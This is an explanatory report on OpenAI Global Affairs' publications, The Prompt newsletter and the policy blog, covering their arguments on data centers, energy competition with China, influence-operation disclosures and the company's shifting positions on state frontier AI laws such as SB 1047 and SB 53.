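# OpenAI Global Affairs' publications: "The Prompt" newsletter and the policy blog

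## What does OpenAI Global Affairs publish, and for whom?

Global Affairs is the team that handles public policy, government relations and political communication at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It publishes in two main places. The Prompt is a free Substack newsletter written mainly for readers in Washington. The policy blog is the "Global Affairs" section of OpenAI's website, where the company posts proposals, letters to officials and announcements. Since 2024 OpenAI has used these channels to argue about data centers and energy, competition with China, and which level of government should write the rules for AI.

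Chris Lehane, OpenAI's Chief Global Affairs Officer, leads the team. He took over the company's policy work from Anna Makanju in 2024, when he became vice president of global policy, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *OpenAI Names Political Veteran Lehane as Head of Global Policy*. He had previously worked in the Clinton White House and at Airbnb. Makanju stayed at OpenAI, and *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, a February 2026 issue of The Prompt, lists her as a co-author of a paper on AI and international security.

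Three terms come up on almost every page of this material. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, the kind that AI safety laws single out. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. "Democratic AI" is OpenAI's own, looser phrase, and usually means AI built by the US and its allies, as opposed to "autocratic AI" from China. But OpenAI's *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025) also uses it for AI "where people decide how they want to use AI". Readers often have to work out from the context whether the phrase refers to a model's country of origin or its users' freedom.

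### The newsletter

The Prompt started in 2025, most likely in May. The archive on the company's community site, OpenAI's *The Prompt*, includes the opening issue, "Welcome to The Prompt", but has no dates, so the start has to be estimated from later issues. Reletter's *The Prompt*, an entry in a commercial newsletter directory, lists 58 issues by mid-June 2026, which would put the first in early May 2025 if the newsletter came out every week. The archive suggests a similar date, since OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front*, an issue about the Chinese company Zhipu AI from late June 2025, comes five places after the welcome issue.

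The newsletter may at first have been called "ChatAGI". Reletter lists it under an old address containing "chatagi", with the author line "DC people @OpenAI, working out AGI for ourselves and others". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the technology OpenAI exists to build.) The earlier title is only a guess, since every issue in OpenAI's archive has the present name.

Issues of The Prompt from 2025 and early 2026 carried the tagline "AI for DC", which strongly suggests that it was meant for a Washington policy audience. In August 2025 subscribers could choose a weekly US edition, a monthly EU edition, or both.

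Most of the text uses "we" and has no byline. In early 2026, however, Adam Cohen, then head of economic policy, and Ronnie Chatterji, the chief economist, signed pieces in OpenAI's *A Different Path on Local News*, and Sasha Baker, head of national security policy, signed one in the February issue. Lehane writes occasional special editions under his own name. His *Special Edition* on the 2026 midterms ends with a notice that the newsletter's bench of authors and contributors "is loaded up with former journalists". The style fits that background, with short items, a hook at the top, and considerable effort to make tariffs and chips readable.

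It is hard to establish how many people read the newsletter. Reletter shows the subscriber count only to paying customers. The five issues from May and June 2026 on Reletter's page had between eight and twelve reactions each, and Reletter listed the newsletter at number 171 in a Substack chart. Lehane's long essay of November 2026 had four likes. These numbers are tiny for a company with over a billion users, but they are a poor measure of reach because people who read a newsletter in their inbox rarely click a heart, and a newsletter written for congressional staff does not need a mass audience. There is no public data showing that congressional staff read it, though. Reporters sometimes pick up what Lehane writes, which is a better sign of reach.

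### One issue taken apart

An issue from August 2026, *Pacing Our Model Development*, shows how much one issue can cover. It opened, under the label [Policy], with the news that OpenAI was slowing some of its most advanced training runs to work on safeguards. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a training method that uses feedback to improve how a model behaves, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller-scale training continued, and OpenAI added that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The same item was also partly a product notice, previewing Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns of serious abuse in customers' material without giving OpenAI's staff access to it.

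[Perspective] came next and is about money. By then, businesses supplied over half of OpenAI's revenue. Six months after the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, tens of thousands of advertisers were using the platform, and the ads would reach 31 more European markets the following week. [Perspective] connects these figures through what it calls a flywheel, in which wide access brings scale, scale opens new lines of business, those businesses pay for computing power and research, and the resulting models reach still more people. In this account, advertising helps pay for the vast majority of users, who may never subscribe.

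The argument is useful to a policy team because it presents a commercial plan as a public good. But the writers offer little evidence for it, and give no figure for how much free access the advertising pays for. They also don't address the awkward question, raised by their first item, of what happens to a flywheel that runs on ever more computing power if the pauses in training grow longer.

The rest is a digest. Under [Video], Lehane explains the flywheel again, in a conversation with Morgan Dwyer, the head of policy development. The [Weekly wrap] then covers, in a paragraph each:

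- ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards for users aged 13 to 17;
- an AI infrastructure project of about 8 gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio, with a forecast of 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones, a $40 million community fund, and up to $84 million in credits for students to use OpenAI's coding tool, Codex;
- a call to amend SB 53, California's frontier safety law, so that developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training as well;
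- stories from users, and press coverage of ChatGPT as a way to save on school supplies.

The request to change a state law is shorter than the user stories. The final part, [Disclosure], is one line about who made the graphics.

*Open Weights and Open Gates*, published a year earlier on 5 August 2025, also has five labelled parts, but two long pieces fill nearly all of it. Under [News], OpenAI introduced its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and argued that the country with the most widely adopted models sets the standards that others follow. Under [Insight], it discussed Google, which a federal court had found to hold an illegal monopoly in search. OpenAI wanted the court to bar Google from exclusive default deals on phones and browsers, and proposed that older platforms share data from their unrelated products or stop reserving it for their own AI. It also wanted standard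 interfaces that any AI model could connect to. The three short parts are [Prompt], a question for readers to ask ChatGPT; [About], a notice for the company's event series; and the same [Disclosure] about graphics.

OpenAI's commercial interest was as plain in the 2025 issue as in the 2026 issue. In 2025 it was asking for a remedy against a rival, and one of its people had testified in the case. The 2025 issue gave an official a list of measures to accept or reject, with reasons. The 2026 issue contained less argument and was closer to a company bulletin with a policy item at the top. Two issues are a small sample, but the newsletter's standing greeting changed in the same direction. Through June 2026, OpenAI opened by saying that AI "isn't well understood" and that its staff could share what they learn. By August, it was promising a recap of recent updates and favorite ways of using its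 tools.

### The policy blog

OpenAI publishes its formal documents on its website. *Global Affairs* is one of several sections in the company's newsroom, alongside Research, Product, Safety and others. Its posts include letters to officials, partnership announcements and policy proposals such as a child safety blueprint. In December 2025, OpenAI used the section to launch a training hub for journalists with the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, published there in August 2026, announced help for the bodies that oversee government use of AI in national security.

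Threat reports go under the same heading. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. Behind the institute, investigators found copied academic work, an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably, and efforts to hide the operators' Russian origins. They said the campaign seemed to have reached few people. Unlike a letter asking for a law, a report like this draws on account records that only OpenAI holds.

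The blog's audience is also wider than the newsletter's. A site map that OpenAI generated in June 2026 lists more than fifty language versions of the child safety blueprint, from Amharic to Vietnamese.

The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) posted on 3 June 2026 is the best single statement of what the company wants. It starts from five principles: democratization (by which OpenAI means resisting the concentration of power), empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under adaptability, OpenAI promises to revise its positions as it learns more. Its priorities cover frontier safety, young people, education, work, deepfakes, and infrastructure and energy.

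OpenAI's policy proposals vary in firmness. On frontier safety, OpenAI wants Congress to require evaluations of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests such models under agreements with developers. It also wants CAISI to track progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. It supports preempting state laws only if a comprehensive federal framework is already in place and those laws address the same frontier risks. On energy, it asks state utility commissions to set special rates for very large customers so that data centers pay the extra costs they cause. For teenagers, it proposes age checks, parental controls, independent audits and limits on targeted advertising.

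Unlike the energy passage, the passage on work gives a legislator little to start drafting from. OpenAI commits to developing, with policymakers, an agenda that "contemplates" portable benefits, tax modernization and public wealth funds, but it gives no rate, size or date for any of them.

Essays under the neighboring heading "Intelligence Age" have a different standing from Global Affairs' own publications. Dean Ball, who heads a small OpenAI team called Strategic Futures, launched that blog in August 2026. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) described its subject as the danger that governments with automated armies, police and tax bases may no longer need the consent of their people. He opened with a notice that the views were his own and that later posts would generally carry only their authors' views too. A similar note appears above *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an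 essay he adapted from a lecture at Harvard. Ball's team is also managed separately. In a note for the Foundation for American Innovation about his new job, he wrote that the team reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and works with policy staff from Global Affairs among others.

A reader can therefore hold OpenAI to a proposal published under "Global Affairs", but only Ball to an essay by Ball. Lehane's special editions are harder to classify, because he presents them as personal essays but writes as the company's chief of global affairs, in the company's newsletter.

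### How a message travels

OpenAI repeats material across its channels. In August 2025 it wrote to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, about AI regulation. It posted the letter on its website and then led an issue of The Prompt, *Harmonizing US AI Regulation*, with the letter's proposal. It also wrote about its training hub for journalists first on the blog and then in the newsletter.

The press sometimes reports on an essay before newsletter subscribers receive it. On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, reported on a memo by Lehane about the next presidential race. The headline featured his sharpest line, which likened support for a ban on new data centers to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. Subscribers received the essay two days later as Lehane (2026), *Special Edition*, with a milder subtitle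 about five questions for candidates. The newsletter can also cite press coverage, as its item on school supplies did with *USA Today*.

### Main documents, 2024 to 2026

- August 2024: letter opposing SB 1047, a California frontier safety bill.
- Autumn 2024: *Infrastructure Is Destiny*, a paper on the economic returns from AI data centers.
- January 2025: *Economic Blueprint*, a set of proposals for US AI policy.
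- March 2025: response to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan.
- May 2025 (estimated): first issue of The Prompt.
- August 2025: letter to Governor Newsom on harmonizing AI rules.
- October 2025: letter to the White House on infrastructure, manufacturing and workforce training.
- May 2026: *Intelligence as a Utility*, the first issue of The Prompt to endorse legislation.
- May 2026: *"Reverse Federalism" for AI*, an issue on state AI laws.
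- June 2026: public policy agenda, and a blueprint for a stronger CAISI.
- August 2026: *Pacing Our Model Development*, the issue on the training pause.
- September 2026: call for a US-led coalition on AI safety, which Ruberry covered in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026).
- 4 November 2026: *2028 – The AI Election*, Lehane's special edition.
- 5 November 2026: *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*.

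## What have the publications argued about infrastructure and China?

OpenAI argues that leadership in AI depends on computing power, which in turn depends on chips, electricity and construction. Because China is building power plants much faster than the US, OpenAI says the US government should help the industry build data centers faster in the US by approving projects sooner and carrying some of the financial risk. OpenAI has hardly changed this argument since 2024, but it has changed what it asks for. In 2024 it was writing for officials who feared losing the AI race, and by November 2026 it was also writing for people who might live next to a data center.

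### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) is mostly about money. OpenAI estimated that infrastructure funds around the world had $175 billion waiting to be committed, and argued that it would go to either US-backed or China-backed projects. "There is no third option," it wrote. It asked for little beyond a partnership between government and industry and policies favoring new energy and data centers, but its estimates were much more specific. It said a campus drawing 5 gigawatts (one gigawatt is roughly enough for a small American city) would cost $100 billion, hold 2 million AI chips, and need 14,000 construction workers and later 4,000 permanent staff. OpenAI calculated that one such campus in Texas would create or support 44,340 jobs during construction and 48,279 once it was running.

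The $175 billion figure doesn't support the argument OpenAI based on it. According to a footnote, OpenAI added up funds that invest in energy, renewables, telecommunications and utilities. Such funds can buy a wind farm in Spain or phone masts in Brazil, so the money didn't have to go to either the US or China. Yet by January 2025 OpenAI was describing the same sum as "awaiting investment in AI projects". Lehane also used the figure in a Brunswick Review interview, *A Race for the World*, where he called the contest with China "a zero-sum game".

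The job numbers come from an input-output model, which traces how spending at a site passes through suppliers and workers' wages to the rest of the economy. OpenAI left out new power plants and chip factories, which it said made its estimates intentionally low. But models of this kind usually ignore what the same workers and money would have done otherwise, and the estimates for a running campus rest on OpenAI's own guess that it would earn $40 billion a year. The paper assumed 800 permanent staff per gigawatt. One rough check is the later 8 GW project in Pike County, Ohio, which OpenAI described in August 2026. The forecast there was 2,500 permanent jobs, or about 310 per gigawatt, and more construction jobs per gigawatt than in the paper.

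OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (January 2025), turned the argument into a list of requests. OpenAI wanted "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits for solar arrays, wind farms and reactors, a "National AI Infrastructure Highway" to connect regional power and communication grids, and a "Compact for AI" in which US allies would share capital, supply chains and security standards. It also asked for "federal backstops". OpenAI argued that private markets alone might not pay for everything, so the government could promise to buy some of the output and make borrowing cheaper.

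In its March 2025 response to the White House's request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited China to support much more than construction. Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that the company wanted a clear copyright exemption for AI training, on the grounds that Chinese developers probably had the same data. It also wanted the government to use more AI and to let more countries buy advanced US chips without a cap if they committed to "democratic AI principles". OpenAI cited China in its request to override state AI laws too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal.

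Electricity moved to the center in September 2025 with OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). Here OpenAI asked for:

- faster grid connections for data centers that can cut their power use at peak times;
- federal loans for fusion, geothermal, advanced nuclear and storage projects linked to AI;
- federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy US-made chips;
- use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put strategic orders first in line, to obtain gas turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment.

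The loan guarantees would have helped OpenAI most directly, since it buys so many chips. The others would have helped most companies that need power.

In October 2025, OpenAI sent an 11-page letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), OpenAI's post about the letter, warned of an "electron gap" with China and called for a national project to build 100 GW of new energy capacity a year, about twice what the US added in 2024. According to Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid*, the letter also proposed new transmission lines and a strategic reserve of raw materials for AI infrastructure. Citing an internal analysis, OpenAI predicted that the first $1 trillion of investment would add more than 5 percent to GDP over three years. It also estimated that the work would require the equivalent of 20 percent of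 the country's existing skilled tradespeople over five years, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could build so much so quickly.

In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI announced that Stargate, its own construction program, had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the US by 2029. Securing capacity means having sites and contracts, so construction may not have started on some of it.

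The emphasis changed on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, when OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced a National Community Compact, with commitments to the places where the company builds, and a policy blueprint for "compute campuses", its new name for data centers. OpenAI mentioned cheaper AI and wider access before keeping America "at the forefront of the technology". The main promise, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), was to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. That wording would exclude campuses that OpenAI rents from a partner. OpenAI also proposed industry-wide rules to protect residents.

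The timing made the pledges look like a reaction to the vote, and Combs (2026) presented them that way in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*, reported the company's claim that it was preparing the pledges before Americans voted strongly against the data center boom. That claim has some support. Bisnow's *OpenAI Pledges To Foot Bill For Generating New Power* had covered an earlier promise to fund power for the Stargate sites, and OpenAI had asked states in its June agenda for special rates so that data centers would cover their own costs.

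### Did China add 440 gigawatts?

In *How to Win as an AI Populist*, his essay for midterm candidates, Lehane wrote that China added about 440 GW of energy capacity in 2024 and the US about 50 GW. He gave no source. OpenAI's papers give 429 GW for China and 51 GW for the US. *Electrons Are Destiny* credits the Chinese figure to the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, and to OpenAI's own analysis. An analyst at Climate Energy Finance also gave 429 GW in the Delaware Valley Journal, and the newspaper put the US at about a tenth of that. Lehane's figure for China is therefore around 11 GW too high, but by any of these numbers China added eight to ten times as much capacity as the US.

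OpenAI was less careful with percentages. In September 2025 it wrote that China accounted for more than half of "all global electricity growth" and the US for 12%, citing the International Energy Agency. In the October letter, as Utility Dive quoted it, Lehane wrote that the US contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". That 12% can't be a share of the world's new capacity, because the world total would then be 425 GW, less than the 429 GW China added alone. The letter may be comparing the US with China, since 51 is 12% of 429, but the quoted wording doesn't make this clear.

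The larger problem is that capacity differs from generation. Capacity is the most a power plant can produce at one moment, measured in gigawatts, while generation is what it produces over time, measured in gigawatt-hours. A nuclear plant runs close to its maximum for most of the year, but a solar farm produces nothing at night and less in cloudy weather. According to the *Delaware Valley Journal*, wind and solar made up 83% of China's new capacity in 2024, with another 54 GW from coal and gas.

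If the new wind and solar plants produce 20% of their maximum on average, and the new coal and gas plants 50%, then about 356 GW of wind and solar yields an average of 71 GW, and the coal and gas plants yield 27 GW. China's 429 GW of new capacity would therefore average close to 100 GW of output. These percentages are illustrative, but no plausible choice would bring the average anywhere near 429 GW.

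Much of the capacity the US added in 2024 was also solar and needs a similar discount, so discounting solar doesn't help the US much in a comparison of new capacity. It does weaken OpenAI's claim that China added the equivalent of a third of the US grid in one year, because much of the US grid's 1,251 GW is gas, nuclear and coal plants that can run day and night, as a data center does.

### The Zhipu issue

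OpenAI is also competing with China for customers abroad. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a program to help governments build data centers and offer their citizens local versions of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* reported that the program would begin with ten projects, which OpenAI and the governments would fund together. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that expanding abroad would be one key to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off.

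Seven weeks later, on 25 June, *Chinese Progress at the Front* warned readers of The Prompt about Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up with much the same plan. OpenAI wrote that Zhipu was offering governments and state-owned firms in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Kenya their own language models, private hardware made with Huawei, and advice on governance. According to OpenAI, the goal was "to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before US or European rivals could lock in their own.

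OpenAI gave readers little evidence they could check. It mostly cited its own analysts and listed projects without contract values or documents. It described one customer only as "an unidentified Belt and Road country", a reference to China's program of infrastructure deals abroad. For a safety laboratory in Dubai, it added only that Chinese sources had corroborated the project. Some of the background was better established, such as Zhipu's inclusion on the US Commerce Department's list of restricted companies and a $400 million funding round that included a Saudi fund. OpenAI also said Zhipu had received over $1.4 billion in state-backed investment.

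The outline of OpenAI's account was already public, however. Jiang had reported in *China's Zhipu eyes expansion via Belt and Road Initiative* that Zhipu planned to expand through Belt and Road, was pitching governments on AI systems of their own, and ran joint innovation centers in countries including Indonesia and Vietnam. This information came from Zhipu's own people, which makes OpenAI's account more believable. But companies also say such things to promote themselves, and Zhipu was preparing to go public.

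Press reports made OpenAI's claim stronger. OpenAI had written that Zhipu was "offering" its services abroad, which does not imply that anyone had accepted. Lamba, for Reuters, wrote of progress "in securing government contracts across several regions", and Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground* also described Zhipu as securing contracts.

OpenAI quoted Chinese media calling Zhipu's offer "China's answer to OpenAI for Countries", OpenAI's own program, and ended by promising more reports on China as it built the program out. It didn't say that Zhipu was a rival for the same customers. Quartz did, and added that locking in one's own country's systems was "pretty much what OpenAI is trying to do on behalf of U.S. interests". Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* also called Zhipu a competitor and presented its offer as an alternative to OpenAI for Countries. Lamba's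 Reuters story described OpenAI's program near the end but didn't connect it to Zhipu's offer.

Axios also reported OpenAI's first deal under the program, a large data center in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates was on OpenAI's list of places where Zhipu was seeking business. The country is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so "democratic AI" has to refer to the seller here.

Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no later reply seems to be on record. It is unclear how many of its foreign projects became paying contracts. Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and OpenAI discussed the company again that month in "DeepSeek at 1", an issue marking a year since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to a summary on the Chinese portal NetEase, OpenAI took the listing as a sign that Beijing was willing to turn model companies into national infrastructure.

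### Chinese accounts and American data centers

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that China was interfering in the American debate over data centers. *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for short comments and comic strips in English that argued data centers were raising families' electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted these on X, alongside links to real news stories. The same operators also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad. OpenAI banned the accounts, along with a second group that criticized US tariffs.

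The campaign reached almost nobody. In a discussion that OpenAI (2026) posted on 25 June, Albert Zhang, one of the investigators, said some of the posts had about three views. He suspected the viewers were himself, his colleague Ben Nimmo, and the operator checking that the post had gone up. Nimmo contrasted this with a Russian operation whose posts, all from a single prompt, got from 57 to 155,000 views depending on how many followers the posting account had.

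Views may be the wrong measure of a campaign. In OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a February 2026 issue of The Prompt, Sasha Baker described another Chinese operation that had little engagement. She argued that what mattered was the institution behind it, with hundreds of operators and thousands of accounts. That is a fair reason to publish findings about a failed campaign, but it doesn't show that the campaign was a cause of American opposition to data centers.

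Critics worried that people would treat local opposition as a foreign campaign. In 2025 such opposition blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion, according to figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). The Next Web called the timing convenient for OpenAI, which wanted to build and benefited from portraying opposition as partly foreign. Republican members of Congress had already written to the administration about foreign campaigns against American AI. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected OpenAI's findings to fuel such claims. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, said his team had looked for coordinated Chinese efforts and "haven't found much".

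Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), credited the accounts with an effect that OpenAI's investigators had been careful not to claim. Axios reported near the top of *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) that the campaigns didn't appear to have been effective.

Nimmo replied for OpenAI that "the debate existed already" and that the Chinese operation was trying to interfere in it. Zhang added that OpenAI objected to the deception and was not claiming that all criticism of data centers came from abroad. Xi Jinping, Zhang said, was welcome to criticize American data centers under his own name.

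The investigators' answer is convincing, but their host, Chris Nicholson of Global Affairs, was less careful. He asked whether Americans were getting a taste of life in mainland China, where people "suddenly feel confused and oppose things that might deliver life-saving cures". He agreed there were legitimate views on both sides, but his question still linked opposition to confusion sown by a foreign government, and a few minutes later Zhang explained how few people had seen the campaign's posts. It was also an odd way to talk about electricity bills, a problem OpenAI had promised to help solve.

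### How strong is the China argument?

The best evidence for OpenAI's case comes from people with no commercial stake in it. Fortune (2025) described a stark gap between the Chinese and US grids. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, explained that China plans its energy system years ahead and builds before demand arrives. If AI grows faster than renewable projects can keep up, China can also use idle coal plants. In the US, new power plants face long permitting delays, local opposition and rules that differ from one market to the next. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has made a similar argument, citing its own figure of over 400 GW for China, but it also has a commercial interest because it needs data centers.

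OpenAI is right that the US has trouble building, but it is harder to say how much China's power plants matter to the outcome of the AI race. According to the NetEase summary of "DeepSeek at 1", OpenAI judged that the US still led in model capability and that China's real bottleneck was computing power. By this account, China had plenty of electricity but was short of computing power, which also requires advanced chips. OpenAI hedged its forecast. The Star's *OpenAI expects another 'seismic shock' from China* (2026) quoted its view that the race was "complex and challenging to forecast", and NetEase reported that OpenAI thought a shock might come in hardware.

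Both claims can be true, since chips may hold China back while power holds back the US. In that case, the useful question is how much electricity American data centers need, whatever China builds. In 2024 OpenAI cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that growth in US data centers would require about 47 GW of extra capacity through 2030. A year later it asked for 100 GW of new capacity a year. Forecasts for AI had risen by then, and OpenAI also wanted power for factories, but the larger number fits a race with China better than it fits any estimate of need that OpenAI published alongside it.

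Transformer argues that the story of an AI race with China mainly serves the companies that tell it. It reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer also argues that the story gets China wrong, because the country's main AI plan is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which is a possible source of bias.

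The figures on Chinese power plants are accurate enough, and OpenAI's interest in the claim doesn't make it false. The criticism is much stronger for March 2025, when OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build data centers, relax copyright and override state laws. Slow permits do hinder the construction of power plants, but they are irrelevant to whether AI companies should pay authors.

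Describing AI as a race may also undermine advocates of AI safety in China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

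## What have they argued about state AI laws, and how did the position change?

OpenAI has wanted one set of national rules for frontier models since 2024, but it has changed its position on how strict those rules should be and what states should do until Congress writes them. In 2024 and 2025, it tried to keep California from regulating frontier models, or at least to win an exemption. In May 2026, it began endorsing bills in its newsletter, and by August it was asking California to make an existing law stricter. It still wants Congress to override such laws eventually.

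### Federal rules, then federal relief

California's SB 1047 would have required safety testing of some models before release. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the dangers at issue, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, concerned national security. He said that federal agencies had the experts and that states would compete with them for scarce talent. He also warned that engineers might leave California. He left narrower subjects, such as bias in hiring and deepfakes, to the states and invited them to help build data centers and power plants.

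Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the bill's safety protocols but didn't say what was wrong with the protocols. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), compared the company unfavorably with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then judged the bill likely beneficial on balance. They wrote that OpenAI had "chosen to fearmonger and offer excuses". Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

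In its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in return for preemption of state laws, and no longer asked for binding federal rules to replace them. Meyer reported that the proposed framework would give companies a single "front door" to federal agencies and "glide paths" toward government contracts, but would set no rules. OpenAI suggested that a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, could oversee the framework, although the Trump administration had already gutted the institute through mass firings.

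Oliver Roberts, an adjunct law professor who also runs a law firm's AI practice and an AI company, argued for one national standard in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). OpenAI had asked for "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills". Roberts argued that companies could face 50 different safety standards and 50 reporting agencies, and that California could set policy for the whole country because the leading labs are there. He thought states were badly equipped to regulate a technology that affects national security. He said Congress could regulate the training, testing and deployment of frontier models while states kept control of uses such as job interviews, or it might block state rules without writing any of its own.

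A single standard would clearly be cheaper to follow than 50, but the count of 781 covered pending bills on every kind of AI, and Roberts noted that many states were concentrating on particular uses. By mid-2026 three states had passed frontier safety laws, which OpenAI described as sharing common requirements. The patchwork it had warned about had therefore not appeared in frontier safety, where it most wanted preemption.

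### The letter to Governor Newsom

After the veto, Wiener wrote SB 53, which relies more on disclosure than on testing. The legislature was still considering it on 11 August 2025, when Lehane wrote to Newsom. Lehane (2025) did not name the bill in his letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or entered "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency", such as CAISI. Policy people call this deemed compliance. OpenAI already had a CAISI agreement and had said it would sign the Code.

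The Code is a voluntary document that developers can use to show they are following the EU's AI Act. CAISI agreements are also voluntary, and OpenAI's agreement covered tests of capabilities relevant to national security. Under Lehane's wording, a developer could have qualified by signing either one, whether or not it kept its promises.

The table compares the main duties in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as Newsom signed it, with the duties such a developer would still have had to California. The most extensive duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

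| Duty under SB 53 | With a CAISI agreement instead |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Voluntary |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments | Voluntary; CAISI's findings may stay secret |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No report to the state |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No report to the state |
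| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No specific duty |
| Protect safety whistleblowers and give them an anonymous channel | General California whistleblower law only |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | No fine under this law |

Lehane may not have meant to include the whistleblower rules, but his phrase "state requirements" had no exceptions. A company that signed the EU Code would have kept more of these duties, since the Code covers many of the same subjects, but it would have owed them to Europe. nomadsvagabonds also objected in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the Code leaves public disclosure optional.

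In August 2025, the bill was also tougher than the law in the table. A July analysis for the California State Assembly describes annual third-party audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols. Lehane's rule would have replaced those audits as well.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". Whoever was right, the accusation had legal weight only because California law required OpenAI to follow its framework.

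In a line-by-line critique, nomadsvagabonds argued that Lehane was asking for substitution and calling it harmonization. To harmonize rules, governments align their definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, but each keeps its power to enforce. Lehane's proposal would have removed that power from California. Several sentences that the critique presents as quotations don't appear in the published letter, but the distinction still applies to what Lehane wrote.

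Lehane had a better argument about expertise. Federal agencies can run tests that need classified information, which states cannot do. Even nomadsvagabonds partly agreed, but answered that California can still require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. SB 53 did not require the state to test models, so the case for federal testing was no reason to waive it.

### The blog post about the letter

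The next day OpenAI (2025) presented the proposal to a wider audience. The post opened with a "patchwork" and 1,000 state bills, neither of which Lehane had mentioned. He had discussed the EU Code before the federal agreement and said OpenAI intended to sign the Code. In the post, OpenAI reversed the order and noted that it had signed.

Lehane had asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had impeded "rapid innovation and transition technology". The post uses "transistor innovation", which is presumably what he meant. The comparison is weak because the federal government ran and funded the American space program and set requirements for its contractors.

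Both texts also contain a warning about a "CEQA for AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, requires environmental reviews of individual projects, and opponents can use it to delay them in court. OpenAI said in the post that CEQA had made housing much harder to build. But SB 53 requires no such reviews. Apart from whistleblower cases, only the attorney general can sue under it, and only for fines.

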